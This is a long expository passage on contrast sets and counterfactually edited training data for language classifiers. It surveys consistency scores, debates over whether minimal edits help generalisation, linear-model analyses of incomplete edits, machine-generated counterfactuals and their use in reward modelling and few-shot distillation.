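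| Version | Correct order | Order of mention | Selection always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed a normal progression *once* she was picked | selection first | wrong | right |
| *Once* she was picked, she followed a normal progression | selection first | right | right |
| She followed a normal progression *before* she was picked | progression first | right | wrong |

Each rule gets two of the three items right (67%), but neither gets the whole set right, so their consistency is zero. The second version is useful even though its answer is the same as the original's, because without it a model could pass by using the rule that "once" means the event mentioned first happened later.

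Contrast consistency was much lower than accuracy on most of the datasets. The following scores are percentages.

| Dataset and task | Original tests | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, verdict of a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
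| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2, whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English, which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

To check whether the edited examples were just harder or badly written, members of the team took the tests on four of the datasets, using examples that someone else had edited. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. Their largest gap was 6.8 points, on a dataset about what pronouns refer to, where the model's accuracy fell by 15.1 points. The edited examples were therefore slightly harder in places, but this explains only part of the models' losses.

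The film reviews also allow a rough comparison between experts and paid workers, because both groups edited the same test reviews. BERT scored 84.2% on the experts' versions, with the same set-up and training data as in the earlier study. It had scored 88.3% on the workers' versions after training on 19,000 originals.

The last row of the table involves sentences such as "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders." The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" here, but to "demanded" if the clerics demand talks "with great urgency". A program that always chose the same word for both versions would get one right in each pair, so its average accuracy would be 50% and its consistency zero. The actual program came close to this. It got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs, compared with about 30% (0.647 × 0.460) if its successes on originals and edits had been independent.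 Gardner and his co-authors conclude that it mostly ignored the content of the phrase and relied on which word usually goes with "with".

Low consistency alone doesn't prove this, since an inaccurate model can't be very consistent. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out what is possible at each level of accuracy. If a test has n pairs and the model gets a of the 2n items right, the number of pairs with both items right lies between

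max(0, a − n) and a ÷ 2, rounded down.

The program for attaching phrases got about 166 of 300 items right, so between 16 and 83 of its 150 pairs could have been consistent, and 26 were. Johnson and Marasović calculate that an equally accurate model whose correct answers fell at random would almost never have so few. A model on another of the ten datasets, about applying causes and effects to new situations, had nearly the same consistency (17.6%) but matched or beat an equally accurate random model 97.8% of the time, because its accuracy was lower (40.1% against 55.3%). The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, which is rarely true, but it shows that consistency should be read alongside accuracy, and it suggests that the two models had different faults.

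### Moral judgements scored in groups

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Three of its five tasks (justice, duties and virtues) use a similar rule, under which a model gets credit for a group of related examples only if it classifies all of them correctly.

Part of the justice task concerns what people deserve. Workers wrote claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable, with only small differences in wording. The researchers call each group a contrast set. A typical item about duties starts with a request, such as walking someone's dog now, and asks whether an excuse is reasonable. It is reasonable to refuse because the dog was walked half an hour ago, but not because the neighbors don't walk theirs. A model that guesses has a (1/2)⁴,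 or 6.3%, chance of getting all four items in a group right, which the paper reports as the random baseline for both tasks.

For the virtue task, workers wrote pairs of similar scenarios that show different character traits. In one pair, a man sees someone running for the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. Each scenario comes with five possible traits, one of which fits. The random baseline of 8.2% matches a model that randomly marks each trait as fitting one time in five, since 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.082. The score therefore seems to group the five traits of one scenario, so a model could get credit for the polite version even if it failed on the rude one.

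The other two tasks score each answer separately rather than in groups. For well-being, the model ranks two scenarios by how pleasant they are and gets credit for each correct ranking. For everyday moral judgements, the score is accuracy.

ALBERT-xxlarge, a 2019 model, had the highest average, scoring 59.9% on justice and 85.1% on everyday judgements. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because the justice score is the percentage of groups of four that the model got entirely right. If its errors were independent, a score of 59.9% would require about 88% accuracy on single items. On a harder version of the tests, from which the researchers had removed examples with easy cues, the model scored 38.2% on justice and 59.0% on everyday judgements.

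### Scores of newer models

All the model scores so far come from 2019 and 2020 and are out of date. The models were far smaller than current ones, and most could do only the one task they were fine-tuned for. Recent evidence on small edits comes from other tests and is mixed.

CondaQA, which is closely related to the ten datasets, contains questions about Wikipedia passages that include a negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) explains that workers edited each passage, for example by removing the negation, and that a model gets credit only if it answers the question correctly for every version in a group. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) still uses this measure to compare language models.

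*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of reworded logic problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a consistency of 86.6%, but only 50% on problems with one negation inside another. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, or 85.4% when it reasoned explicitly before answering. These figures are not directly comparable with contrast consistency, because a reworded problem may have the same answer as the original. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on programming requests in which changing one word or unit could reverse the task. Fewer than half of the models adapted.

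*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether a model can tell misogynistic language from text that quotes or condemns it. A leading language model labelled all 416 items correctly, but the same model had written them from templates, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle edits by someone else. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that models often scored higher on edits written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original tests, which suggests that some of the edits were too easy.

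### Edited pairs against new ones

An edit that makes a good test may still be a poor use of a training budget. A worker who spends four minutes rewriting a sentence pair could perhaps have written a new one in that time. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this alternative with the inference pairs from the 2019 study. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each of three training sets: the 8,300 pairs that included revisions, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the roughly 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They drew the ordinary set five times so that the result would not depend on one lucky sample.

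They then tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task whose premises come from ten sources of text. The models trained with revisions did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, so adding 6,600 ordinary pairs helped at least as much as adding 6,600 revisions. In an earlier study of yes-or-no reading questions, Khashabi and others found little benefit from edits when edited and new examples cost the same.

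Huang and his co-authors suspect that edited data has too little variety. They counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set and found 60,200 in the ordinary pairs, 42,500 in the set with revisions, and 21,500 in the originals alone. A worker who changes only what is necessary reuses most of the sentence, so each edited pair adds less new language than a fresh one. Engelmann and Carnine's second principle, on showing widely different examples with the same label, was meant to prevent this weakness.

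Models trained with revisions did worse on one test than those trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than those trained on the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues speculate that workers asked for contradictions had added more negations, which would have strengthened the association the edits were supposed to break. They still recommend edited examples for testing, and they think expert guidance might make them useful for training.

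A defence of the method appeared in the same month, although it does not answer this objection directly. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, start with a simple linear model. Suppose a number x₁ measures the tone of a message, a number x₂ measures something about the account, and the two are correlated because they share a cause. The correct output y depends only on x₁. If the learner can measure x₁ perfectly, ordinary regression gives x₂ a weight of zero. If the measurement contains random error, x₂ becomes useful as a second clue to the tone and gets some weight. With all the other variances and coefficients in their model set to 1, and s as the variance of the measurement error, their formulas reduce to

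weight on x₁ = 3 ÷ (3 + 2s), weight on x₂ = s ÷ (3 + 2s).

The weights are 1 and 0 when s = 0, 0.6 and 0.2 when s = 1, and equal when s = 3. The researchers argue that a network trained on limited data is similar because its internal features capture tone imperfectly. If an editor writes both an angry and a calm version of every message, x₁ and x₂ are no longer linked. The account then carries no information about the label, and its weight falls to zero even if tone is measured poorly.

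They tested this idea by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the words that editors change are the ones that determine the label, replacing them should lower the score on text from a new source more than replacing the rest. An SVM trained on intact film reviews scored 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the edited words lowered this by 28.7 points, while replacing all the other words raised it by 1.5.

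They also repeated the comparison at equal size, with 3,400 film reviews in each training set and new test sets balanced between positive and negative. Four kinds of model did better on all three outside sources when their training set included edited reviews. BERT scored 3.3 points higher on Amazon reviews, 10.2 on tweets and 2.3 on Yelp. For inference, however, the paper has only the scrambling experiment, in which replacing the unmarked words lowered accuracy on MNLI as well. It does not compare edited pairs with the same number of ordinary ones, so it does not overturn the finding by Huang and his co-authors.

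The two results are compatible. Genre helps predict the verdict on a film but not on a kitchen appliance, so a model does better on appliance reviews if it ignores genre. MNLI's creators collected their hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, so some of the same writing habits probably carried over, and a model that has stopped relying on them loses a clue that would still have worked. Kaushik, Setlur and their co-authors similarly note that a link between genre and verdict learned from book reviews might fail for appliances but hold for audiobooks. If this is right, MNLI is a fair test of whether edits improve ordinary accuracy but a weak test of whether they remove a shortcut.

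Later work on sentiment partly supports both sides. *CREST* (2023) found that human edits of film reviews helped on all its outside test sets. Machine-written edits equal to 4% of the full dataset helped even more, but when they reached 85%, accuracy on the outside sets began to fall. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) got better results from rewrites that changed more of the text than from minimal ones, although the rewrites still had to stay fairly close to the original. This fits the complaint about variety. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines a further explanation, that editors change only some of the features that determine the label, and a model may learn to ignore the others.

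## What rewritten pairs leave untaught

Suppose the premise of an inference pair is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors nearly always change the verb, a model can label the edited pairs correctly by checking verbs and ignoring numbers. Nitish Joshi and He He use this example in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* to explain why human-edited pairs had helped in some studies and not in others.

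### Why unedited features lose their weight

Joshi and He start with a linear model. They call a feature *robust* if its relation to the label stays the same wherever people use the model, whereas a spurious feature's relation to the label can change.

In the mail filter, harsh words and threats to cancel might both be robust signs of anger, while account type is spurious. Suppose a program measures all three. Among messages marked "escalate", the averages are 0.6 for harsh words, 0.8 for threats and 1 for account type. Among unmarked messages, which make up the other half, they are −0.6, −0.8 and −1. Individual messages vary around these averages in a bell curve with a variance of 1, independently for each measurement. The learner codes "escalate" as 1 and "no mark" as −1, and picks the weights that bring the weighted sum of the measurements as close as possible to the label (least-squares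 regression). The solution is

weight = average among escalated messages ÷ (1 + sum of the squares of all three averages).

The squares add up to 2 (0.36 + 0.64 + 1), so the weights are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33. Account type gets the largest weight because it is the best single clue in this mail.

An edit adds a fixed amount to each of the three measurements, so it can be written as a list of three numbers (a displacement vector). To make an angry message calm, the editor adds (−1.2, −1.6, 0). This subtracts twice the average of each robust feature, so the edited messages match ordinary calm messages on those features, on average. To make a calm message angry, the editor adds (1.2, 1.6, 0). Account type then no longer helps predict the label, as in the linear model of Kaushik and colleagues. Its average among escalated messages becomes zero, and the formula gives weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0. A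 learner would find the same weights in mail where account type was unrelated to the label.

Now suppose the editor softens the harsh words but leaves the threats in, so the edit is (−1.2, 0, 0). Every threat measurement then occurs once with each label, so threats, like account type, appear irrelevant and get a weight of zero.

The table shows the weights after each kind of editing. The last three columns give the percentage of new messages the filter would get right if account type went with the same label as before, was unrelated to the label, or went with the opposite label.

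| Training messages | Harsh words | Threats | Account | Link as before | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| With edits of both robust features | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| With edits of harsh words only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| With edits of threats only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

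Even the weakest set of edits is far better than none if the link reverses, but all three sets lower accuracy if the link persists, which may be part of what happened when Huang and colleagues tested on MNLI. Between these two cases, the result depends on which feature the editor changes.

Joshi and He derive a general condition for the middle case, where the link disappears. They measure a filter's error as the average squared difference between its weighted sum and that of the ideal filter. Let m be the sum of the squared averages of the edited robust features, out of a total of 1 for all robust features. Their proof concludes that incomplete edits do worse than no edits whenever m is below about 0.767. However, one step leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both go with the label. With that correlation included, the errors are

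no edits: 1/6, incomplete edits: 1/2 − m ÷ (1 + m),

and incomplete edits do worse only if m is below 0.5. In the example, m is 0.36 for harsh words and 0.64 for threats, so editing only the threats helps, although the published threshold predicts that it would hurt. The correction narrows the result without overturning it, since edits of a minor feature can still do more harm than good.

### Training on one kind of edit

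Nobody can list the robust features of real sentences, so Joshi and He sorted edits by their form. They used the human-edited inference pairs from the 2019 study and a similar set of yes-or-no reading questions called BoolQ. The counts below include both originals and edits.

| Kind of edit | Example | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | adding "not" to "A dog is fetching" | 200 | 683 |
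| Quantity | "many children" to "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Word swap | "swimming" to "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | "the man" to "the tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" to "the person" | 562 | 44 |
| Phrase swap | "saw the director" to "had just met the director" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

Word swaps, insertions and phrase swaps make up 84% of the inference examples, and negation makes up only 3%. For each of the three common kinds, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 ordinary pairs and 700 edits of them, then compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. They did this with one sample of pairs and, in an appendix, with five. The next table shows how many percentage points the edits added or subtracted on tests of each kind.

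| Edits in training | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps, one sample | +4.5 | −6.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| Word swaps, five samples | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Insertions, one sample | −7.3 | +4.4 | −6.2 | −8.1 | −14.3 | +4.0 |
| Insertions, five samples | −4.0 | +7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
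| Phrase swaps, one sample | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −2.5 | +4.4 |
| Phrase swaps, five samples | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |

Training on word swaps lowered accuracy on all five other kinds of edit with one sample but raised it on all five with five samples. Only insertions caused losses in both versions of the experiment, and their largest loss was on the negation test, which has just 80 examples. The evidence that edits damage a model's grasp of other features is therefore weaker than the main results suggest. The evidence that training on one kind of edit helps most with that same kind is stronger, since word swaps and insertions each did so in both versions. Phrase swaps are an exception, perhaps because replacing a phrase often includes replacing a word. Joshi and He use that overlap to explain why phrase swaps carried over relatively well.

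The losses also shrank when edits made up a small part of the training data. In another experiment, Joshi and He trained on 7,000 examples, 700 of which were edits of one kind. No kind of edit lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points on any test, and the largest gain was 3.6 points. The researchers think the many ordinary pairs keep the model from fitting the edits too closely.

On the reading questions, training on some kinds of edit also improved accuracy on other kinds. The researchers replaced 683 of 9,427 ordinary training questions with edited material. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on word-swap tests from 65.8% to 77.4%. It also added 11.8 points on phrase swaps, 9.8 on quantities and 9.7 on insertions, but only 1.7 on negation. Training on negation edits added 10.3 points on negation and 8.3 on insertions, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on word swaps and 2.2 on phrase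 swaps. Anyone editing training data can expect the model to improve on the kind of edit they add, but whether it improves on other kinds depends on the task and the kinds involved.

### More pairs, and stronger shortcuts

Joshi and He started with insertions alone and added one kind of edit at a time, but kept the dataset at 700 originals and 700 edits. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more kinds.

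Adding more pairs from the existing collection did not have the same effect. Edited inference pairs were better than ordinary ones only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs kept improving the model while the benefit of edited ones levelled off. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues, who used all 8,300 pairs, found no advantage. For reading questions, edited and ordinary examples worked about equally well in training sets of around 1,000, and adding more edited ones lowered scores on questions from another dataset. Joshi and He suspect that the model was fitting the few kinds of edit that workers kept making.

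A stronger pretrained model also gained less. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited pairs and 59.7% after training on ordinary ones, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored lower with edited pairs (70.0%) than with ordinary ones (73.8%). It may have already learned to use most of the features the edits were supposed to teach.

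The edits strengthened at least one shortcut. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with "no" or "not" were contradictions even more often in the edited pairs than in ordinary SNLI pairs. This confirms what Huang and colleagues suspected when models trained on edited pairs did badly on a test with an added negation. On the same test, Joshi and He's models scored 49.6% after training on edited pairs and 57.5% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, they scored 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

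Word overlap is a second shortcut. When more than 90% of the words in a hypothesis also appear in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and the edits strengthened this pattern too. Models from both kinds of training scored below 10% on the "not entailment" examples in a test designed to catch this shortcut. The ordinary pairs had already taught it so thoroughly that scores could hardly fall further because of the edits.

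### Rewriting more of the text

Joshi and He proposed having generative models write more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals*, by Phillip Howard and co-authors, tried larger rewrites instead. Their program takes a sentence from a film review and picks out phrases that name its subject, such as "film" and "source material". A version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, further trained only on text of the opposite sentiment, then writes a new sentence. A search procedure steers it towards including the chosen phrases. One variant of the method stays closer to the original by also keeping the sentence's longest neutral opening. For "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game", the program produced "The motorcycle is the best part of the film, and it's a game changer."

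The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of the four sets below. Each set has 8,173 sentences, and three of the sets include 2,203 rewrites. The minimal machine edits replace sentiment words with their opposites. All scores are percentages.

| Rewrites in training | Human-edited reviews | Contrast sets | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
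| Minimal machine edits | 94.2 | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Larger machine rewrites | 94.8 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human minimal edits | 96.1 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The larger rewrites did better than minimal machine edits on every test, but not better than human edits overall. Compared with human edits, they were 0.2 points ahead on Yelp, level on Amazon and 1.6 behind on tweets. Without the limit on training-set size, the human edits supplied more examples, but the larger rewrites had their biggest lead over them on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences (92.3% against 89.7%). That result is hard to interpret because the GPT-2 models that wrote the rewrites had been trained on SST-2, including its test sentences. The researchers consider it unlikely that those sentences reached the classifier directly.

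The advantage of these larger rewrites over minimal machine edits may not come from variety either, because their labels were also more accurate. Members of the team checked 50 examples from each method, counting ungrammatical ones as failures. They found that only 46% of the larger rewrites reversed the sentiment, compared with 28% for the word-replacement method in the table. The comparison cannot separate the effect of more accurate labels from that of more varied wording.

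Closeness to the original still mattered. The researchers generated several rewrites of each sentence, then trained one model on the closest rewrites and another on the most distant. On contrast sets, the first model scored 89.3% and the second 88.4%. The first model's advantage was smaller on tweets and Amazon reviews, and there was no real difference on Yelp. Results also got worse when the program wrote a new sentence with the opposite sentiment without having to include the required phrases.

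### Borrowing words from real text

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, also wanted more varied edits, but still started from the original text. Their program searches about eight million sentences from real reviews for ones that resemble a given sentence but express the opposite verdict. It reduces these to a list of words and gives the list to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, along with the original review. The prompt also contains four demonstrations and the instructions Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers. GPT-3 then edits the review using words from the list.

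Retrieved words can lead GPT-3 to make a change it would not otherwise make. In one example, the premise was about taxes of "a hundred and thirty five", and the original hypothesis was that the taxes are $135. On its own, GPT-3 wrote a contradiction by adding "not". Given words from a retrieved sentence about someone who spent over $2,000 on a computer she will probably never use, it wrote that the taxes are "probably over $135".

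Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on ordinary IMDb reviews plus 1,700 examples of each kind. The scores are percentages.

| Added examples | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Contrast sets | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary Amazon reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Human minimal edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
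| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3 edits with retrieval | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 86.4 |

Edits made with retrieval beat human edits by 2.3 points on tweets, 2.6 on SST-2 and 0.7 on Yelp, but human edits did better by about two points on both tests made of small edits. These results are better evidence that variety helps than those of *NeuroCounterfactuals*, because the retrieval edits had less accurate labels than the human ones. In a check of 100 generated film reviews, 41 had the wrong label. The method still needs human editors, though, because the researchers trained its search component on 1,700 human-edited reviews.

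Natural language inference shows more clearly what repetitive edits do. Dixit and colleagues added 9,500 edited pairs to MNLI, about 3% of the data, and ran the word-overlap test that had defeated Joshi and He's models. The model scored 68.2% when trained without edits, 64.4% with edits by GPT-3 alone and 72.6% with edits that also used retrieval. GPT-3 alone had produced 1,400 negations and 2,184 word swaps, and retrieval cut these to 691 and 1,073. Dixit and colleagues did not compare these edits with human minimal edits. When they retrieved text with an ordinary search program that looks for shared words, the score fell to 60.5%, so the retrieved text has to suggest a relevant change and not just add miscellaneous words.

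### How small an edit should be

When the two examples in a pair differ by one word, there is little doubt about what changed the label. A larger rewrite leaves several possible explanations, as the red-topped arch with touching uprights did. But a thousand pairs that all change the same sort of word teach a model little about anything else.

An editor can get more coverage by making small edits of different kinds, as well as by making larger edits. Joshi and He's experiment with a fixed number of examples and their linear model both support this. Suppose half the edits soften only the harsh words and the other half remove only the threats. The weights become 0.24 for harsh words, 0.27 for threats and −0.09 for account type. The account weight is slightly negative because each edited message still contains one sign of anger, which the account type helps cancel. If account type is no longer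 correlated with the label, this filter gets 83.3% of messages right, compared with 84.1% when every edit changes both features. Goldman and Kearns's shortest lessons likewise use a separate near miss for each required feature.

It is difficult to get editors to vary their edits. Dixit and colleagues gave people 200 inference pairs to edit, with and without retrieved sentences for inspiration. Edits made with retrieved sentences were further from the originals, with an average edit distance of 0.77 compared with 0.48. The researchers describe this as greater diversity, but both of their measures compare each edit with its original. They don't measure whether the edits differed more from one another, which matters more for coverage.

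*iFlip* (2026) describes a method in which a language model revises an edit in response to feedback. Among the methods the paper compares, those that changed the label more reliably also tended to change more of the text.

Another option is to keep the edits and change the training. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual training objective, cross-entropy, favors edited features for much the same reason as least squares does. An original and its edit differ only in those features, so increasing their weights is the easiest way to separate the two. The paper adds a contrastive objective, which pushes the model's internal representation of each example away from those of all examples in the batch with a different label. Most of these are not edits of that example and differ from it in many ways, so features that the editor left unchanged also help to separate them. With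 the human-edited film reviews and inference pairs, this method beat the alternatives on three of four outside datasets for each task, though some of the gains were slight.

### Evidence from newer models

Joshi and He's models were small by current standards, and as of October 2026 no one seems to have published a repeat of their test across kinds of edit on a current language model. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual edits as little studied. The AmbiBench experiments of 2022 address the related question of whether a model tuned on separating examples for some features does better on features it has not seen.

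*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) has the closest recent design. It trains separate versions of six programming models, some of them on a single type of altered data. It tests each single-type version only on alterations at the same level as those it was trained on, so it cannot show whether the training carries over to other levels.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses edits written by language models for training and human edits for testing. Training on the edits generally improved results on SIB200, a topic-classification dataset in many languages, but consistently lowered them on English inference pairs. This broadly matches the older results, in which edits helped more with sentiment than with inference, but the study does not separate the edits by kind.

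Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, provide related evidence. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model make an answer better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained reward models to prefer the better version. Lengthening an answer to make it clearer also changes its length, so a reward model could learn to prefer length instead of clarity. To counter this, they also matched pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labelled them as ties, since neither answer was relevant and the longer one should not score higher. Of the versions they compared, the one trained without ties did worst. The full method, tested with Google's Gemma-2-9B, ranked answers more accurately than its competitors on 21 of 23 types of irrelevant change, such as paraphrasing or added code, none of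 which had appeared in its training.

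## Pairs written by language models to train other models

The paid workers who edited film reviews in 2019 took about five minutes per review. In *COFFEQA*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took about three seconds to edit a passage. Contrast examples are now quick to write, so the main difficulty is making sure that the new label is correct for each edited text. Several recent studies use a second model to check the edits, discard the ones that fail, and train a smaller model on the rest.

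### Generating and checking edits

Suppose the company with the mail filter has a large model that is good at deciding which messages to escalate but costs too much to run on all its mail, so the company wants to train a small model to do the same job. The company takes a message that the large model escalates and prompts a third model to make the smallest change that would reverse the decision. It then runs the large model on the edited message. If the decision changes, the company adds the original and the edit to the small model's training data. If not, it tries again or drops the message.

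The check is necessary because language models often fail at this kind of editing. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to edit a text so that the models' own classification of it would change. To improve these edits, their method has the model write several for each text. A program then scores each edit by whether the model's prediction changes, how decisively it changes, and how little of the text is different. Finally, preference training makes the best edit more probable relative to the worst one. The baseline was a model fine-tuned on the best edits alone.

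The table gives averages over seven languages for Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. Similarity measures how close an edit is in meaning to the original, up to a maximum of 1.

| Method | Topics, prediction changed | Topics, similarity | Bible verses, prediction changed | Bible verses, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 62% | 0.69 | 53% | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning on the best edits | 71% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.65 |
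| Preference training on best and worst | 68% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.68 |

On topics, ordinary fine-tuning changed the prediction more often than the full method did, but its edits differed more from the originals. On Bible verses, the full method did better on both measures. Even in the best result in the table, 29% of edits failed, so anyone who trained on the edits without checking them would mislabel a large share.

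A check against a model's prediction has a limit, though, because the prediction can change when the correct label doesn't. If the company's large model bases its decisions on account type, changing the sender's account to a free one will stop it from escalating an angry message. That edit passes the check, and the small model learns the account rule from a well-made minimal pair.

### Distilling a classifier from eight examples

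*Knowledge distillation* means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the labels. If the teacher gives "escalate" a probability of 0.6, the student learns that the message is a borderline case, which the label alone would not show. In *few-shot* distillation, the student trains on very few examples.

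Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether a small training set is more useful when it contains edited pairs. They prompted GPT-4o to edit each text and kept an edit only if it changed the teacher's prediction. The main teacher was a version of DeBERTa with 100 million parameters, and the student had 44 million. One student learned from k ordinary examples and the other from k/2 ordinary examples plus an edit of each, so both training sets were the same size.

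The table shows the student's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The first number in each cell is for ordinary examples only, and the second is for the half-edited set.

| Dataset | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1 → 75.8 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 82.3 → 83.7 | 84.6 → 86.0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 71.4 → 83.5 | 87.5 → 89.0 | 91.2 → 90.7 | 91.7 → 91.3 |
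| SST-2 film-review sentences | 61.7 → 71.9 | 75.7 → 82.1 | 84.8 → 85.3 | 89.9 → 89.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 71.4 → 74.0 | 85.5 → 86.0 | 88.5 → 88.8 | 91.6 → 91.3 |
| Tweets | 58.0 → 62.9 | 64.5 → 73.1 | 75.2 → 77.8 | 80.2 → 78.4 |
| CoLA, grammatical or not | 69.3 → 73.9 | 72.1 → 76.9 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 77.1 → 79.1 |

The average gain falls from 7.2 points with 8 examples to 4.7 with 32, 1.0 with 128 and almost zero with 512. On Amazon reviews, training on four originals and four edits worked as well as training on 32 ordinary reviews. On Yelp, it worked less well than training on 16, and the gain of 2.6 points is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points for the half-edited set.

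The figure of eight examples also understates what the method relies on, because the teacher had already learned the task from the full dataset and GPT-4o had to be good enough at the task to write the edits. The result shows how few examples a student needs when two larger models can already do the task, which differs from the situation of an employee who has only forty labelled messages.

The gains disappear partly because a student that gets 92% of film reviews right after training on ordinary examples has few mistakes left for the edits to correct. Hamman and colleagues suggest that the edits may also have become redundant by then. But neither explanation fits the tweets very well, because the student still got about a fifth of them wrong and the edits lowered its score by 1.8 points. The half-edited set contained only 256 different tweets, compared with 512 in the ordinary set, so the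 drop may have come from the lack of variety that Huang and colleagues blamed for their results on inference.

The pattern also depends on the student model. When the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, the edits added only 0.2 points on CoLA with 8 examples but 6.0 points with 128.

Much of the benefit came from the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers trained on labels alone, accuracy fell at every size, and the advantage of the edits became much smaller, although it did not vanish. Their explanation uses logistic regression, a simple model in which the information an example provides about the teacher's weights is proportional to

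p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability the teacher gives to one of the two labels. This is 0.25 for a borderline example with p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with p = 0.99, so the borderline example counts 25 times as much. The argument assumes that edits lie close to the borderline. GPT-4o's edits only have to cross it, however, and they may land far on the other side. The researchers' own illustration changes "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie", and a good teacher is probably as sure about the second sentence as about the first.

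A second argument doesn't need that assumption. It treats each model's decision boundary as a surface that separates the texts with one label from those with the other. An original and its edit lie on opposite sides of the teacher's boundary, so the boundary must cross the line between them. If the student agrees with the teacher about both texts, its boundary must cross the same line. Suppose that no pair is more than a distance α apart, and that every point on either boundary is within a distance ε of one of these crossings. Then

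largest gap between the two boundaries ≤ α + ε.

Small edits reduce α, and varied edits reduce ε. If every edit changes a verb, the crossings may all lie in one region, which would make ε large. This is a geometric version of the problem with incomplete edits. The condition also has to hold for the student's boundary, which nobody knows in advance. If a student follows tone in short messages and account type in long ones, part of its boundary is far from every pair of short messages. The theorem assumes that the condition holds, which rules out such a student. It therefore describes what the pairs must cover but doesn't show that four pairs are enough.

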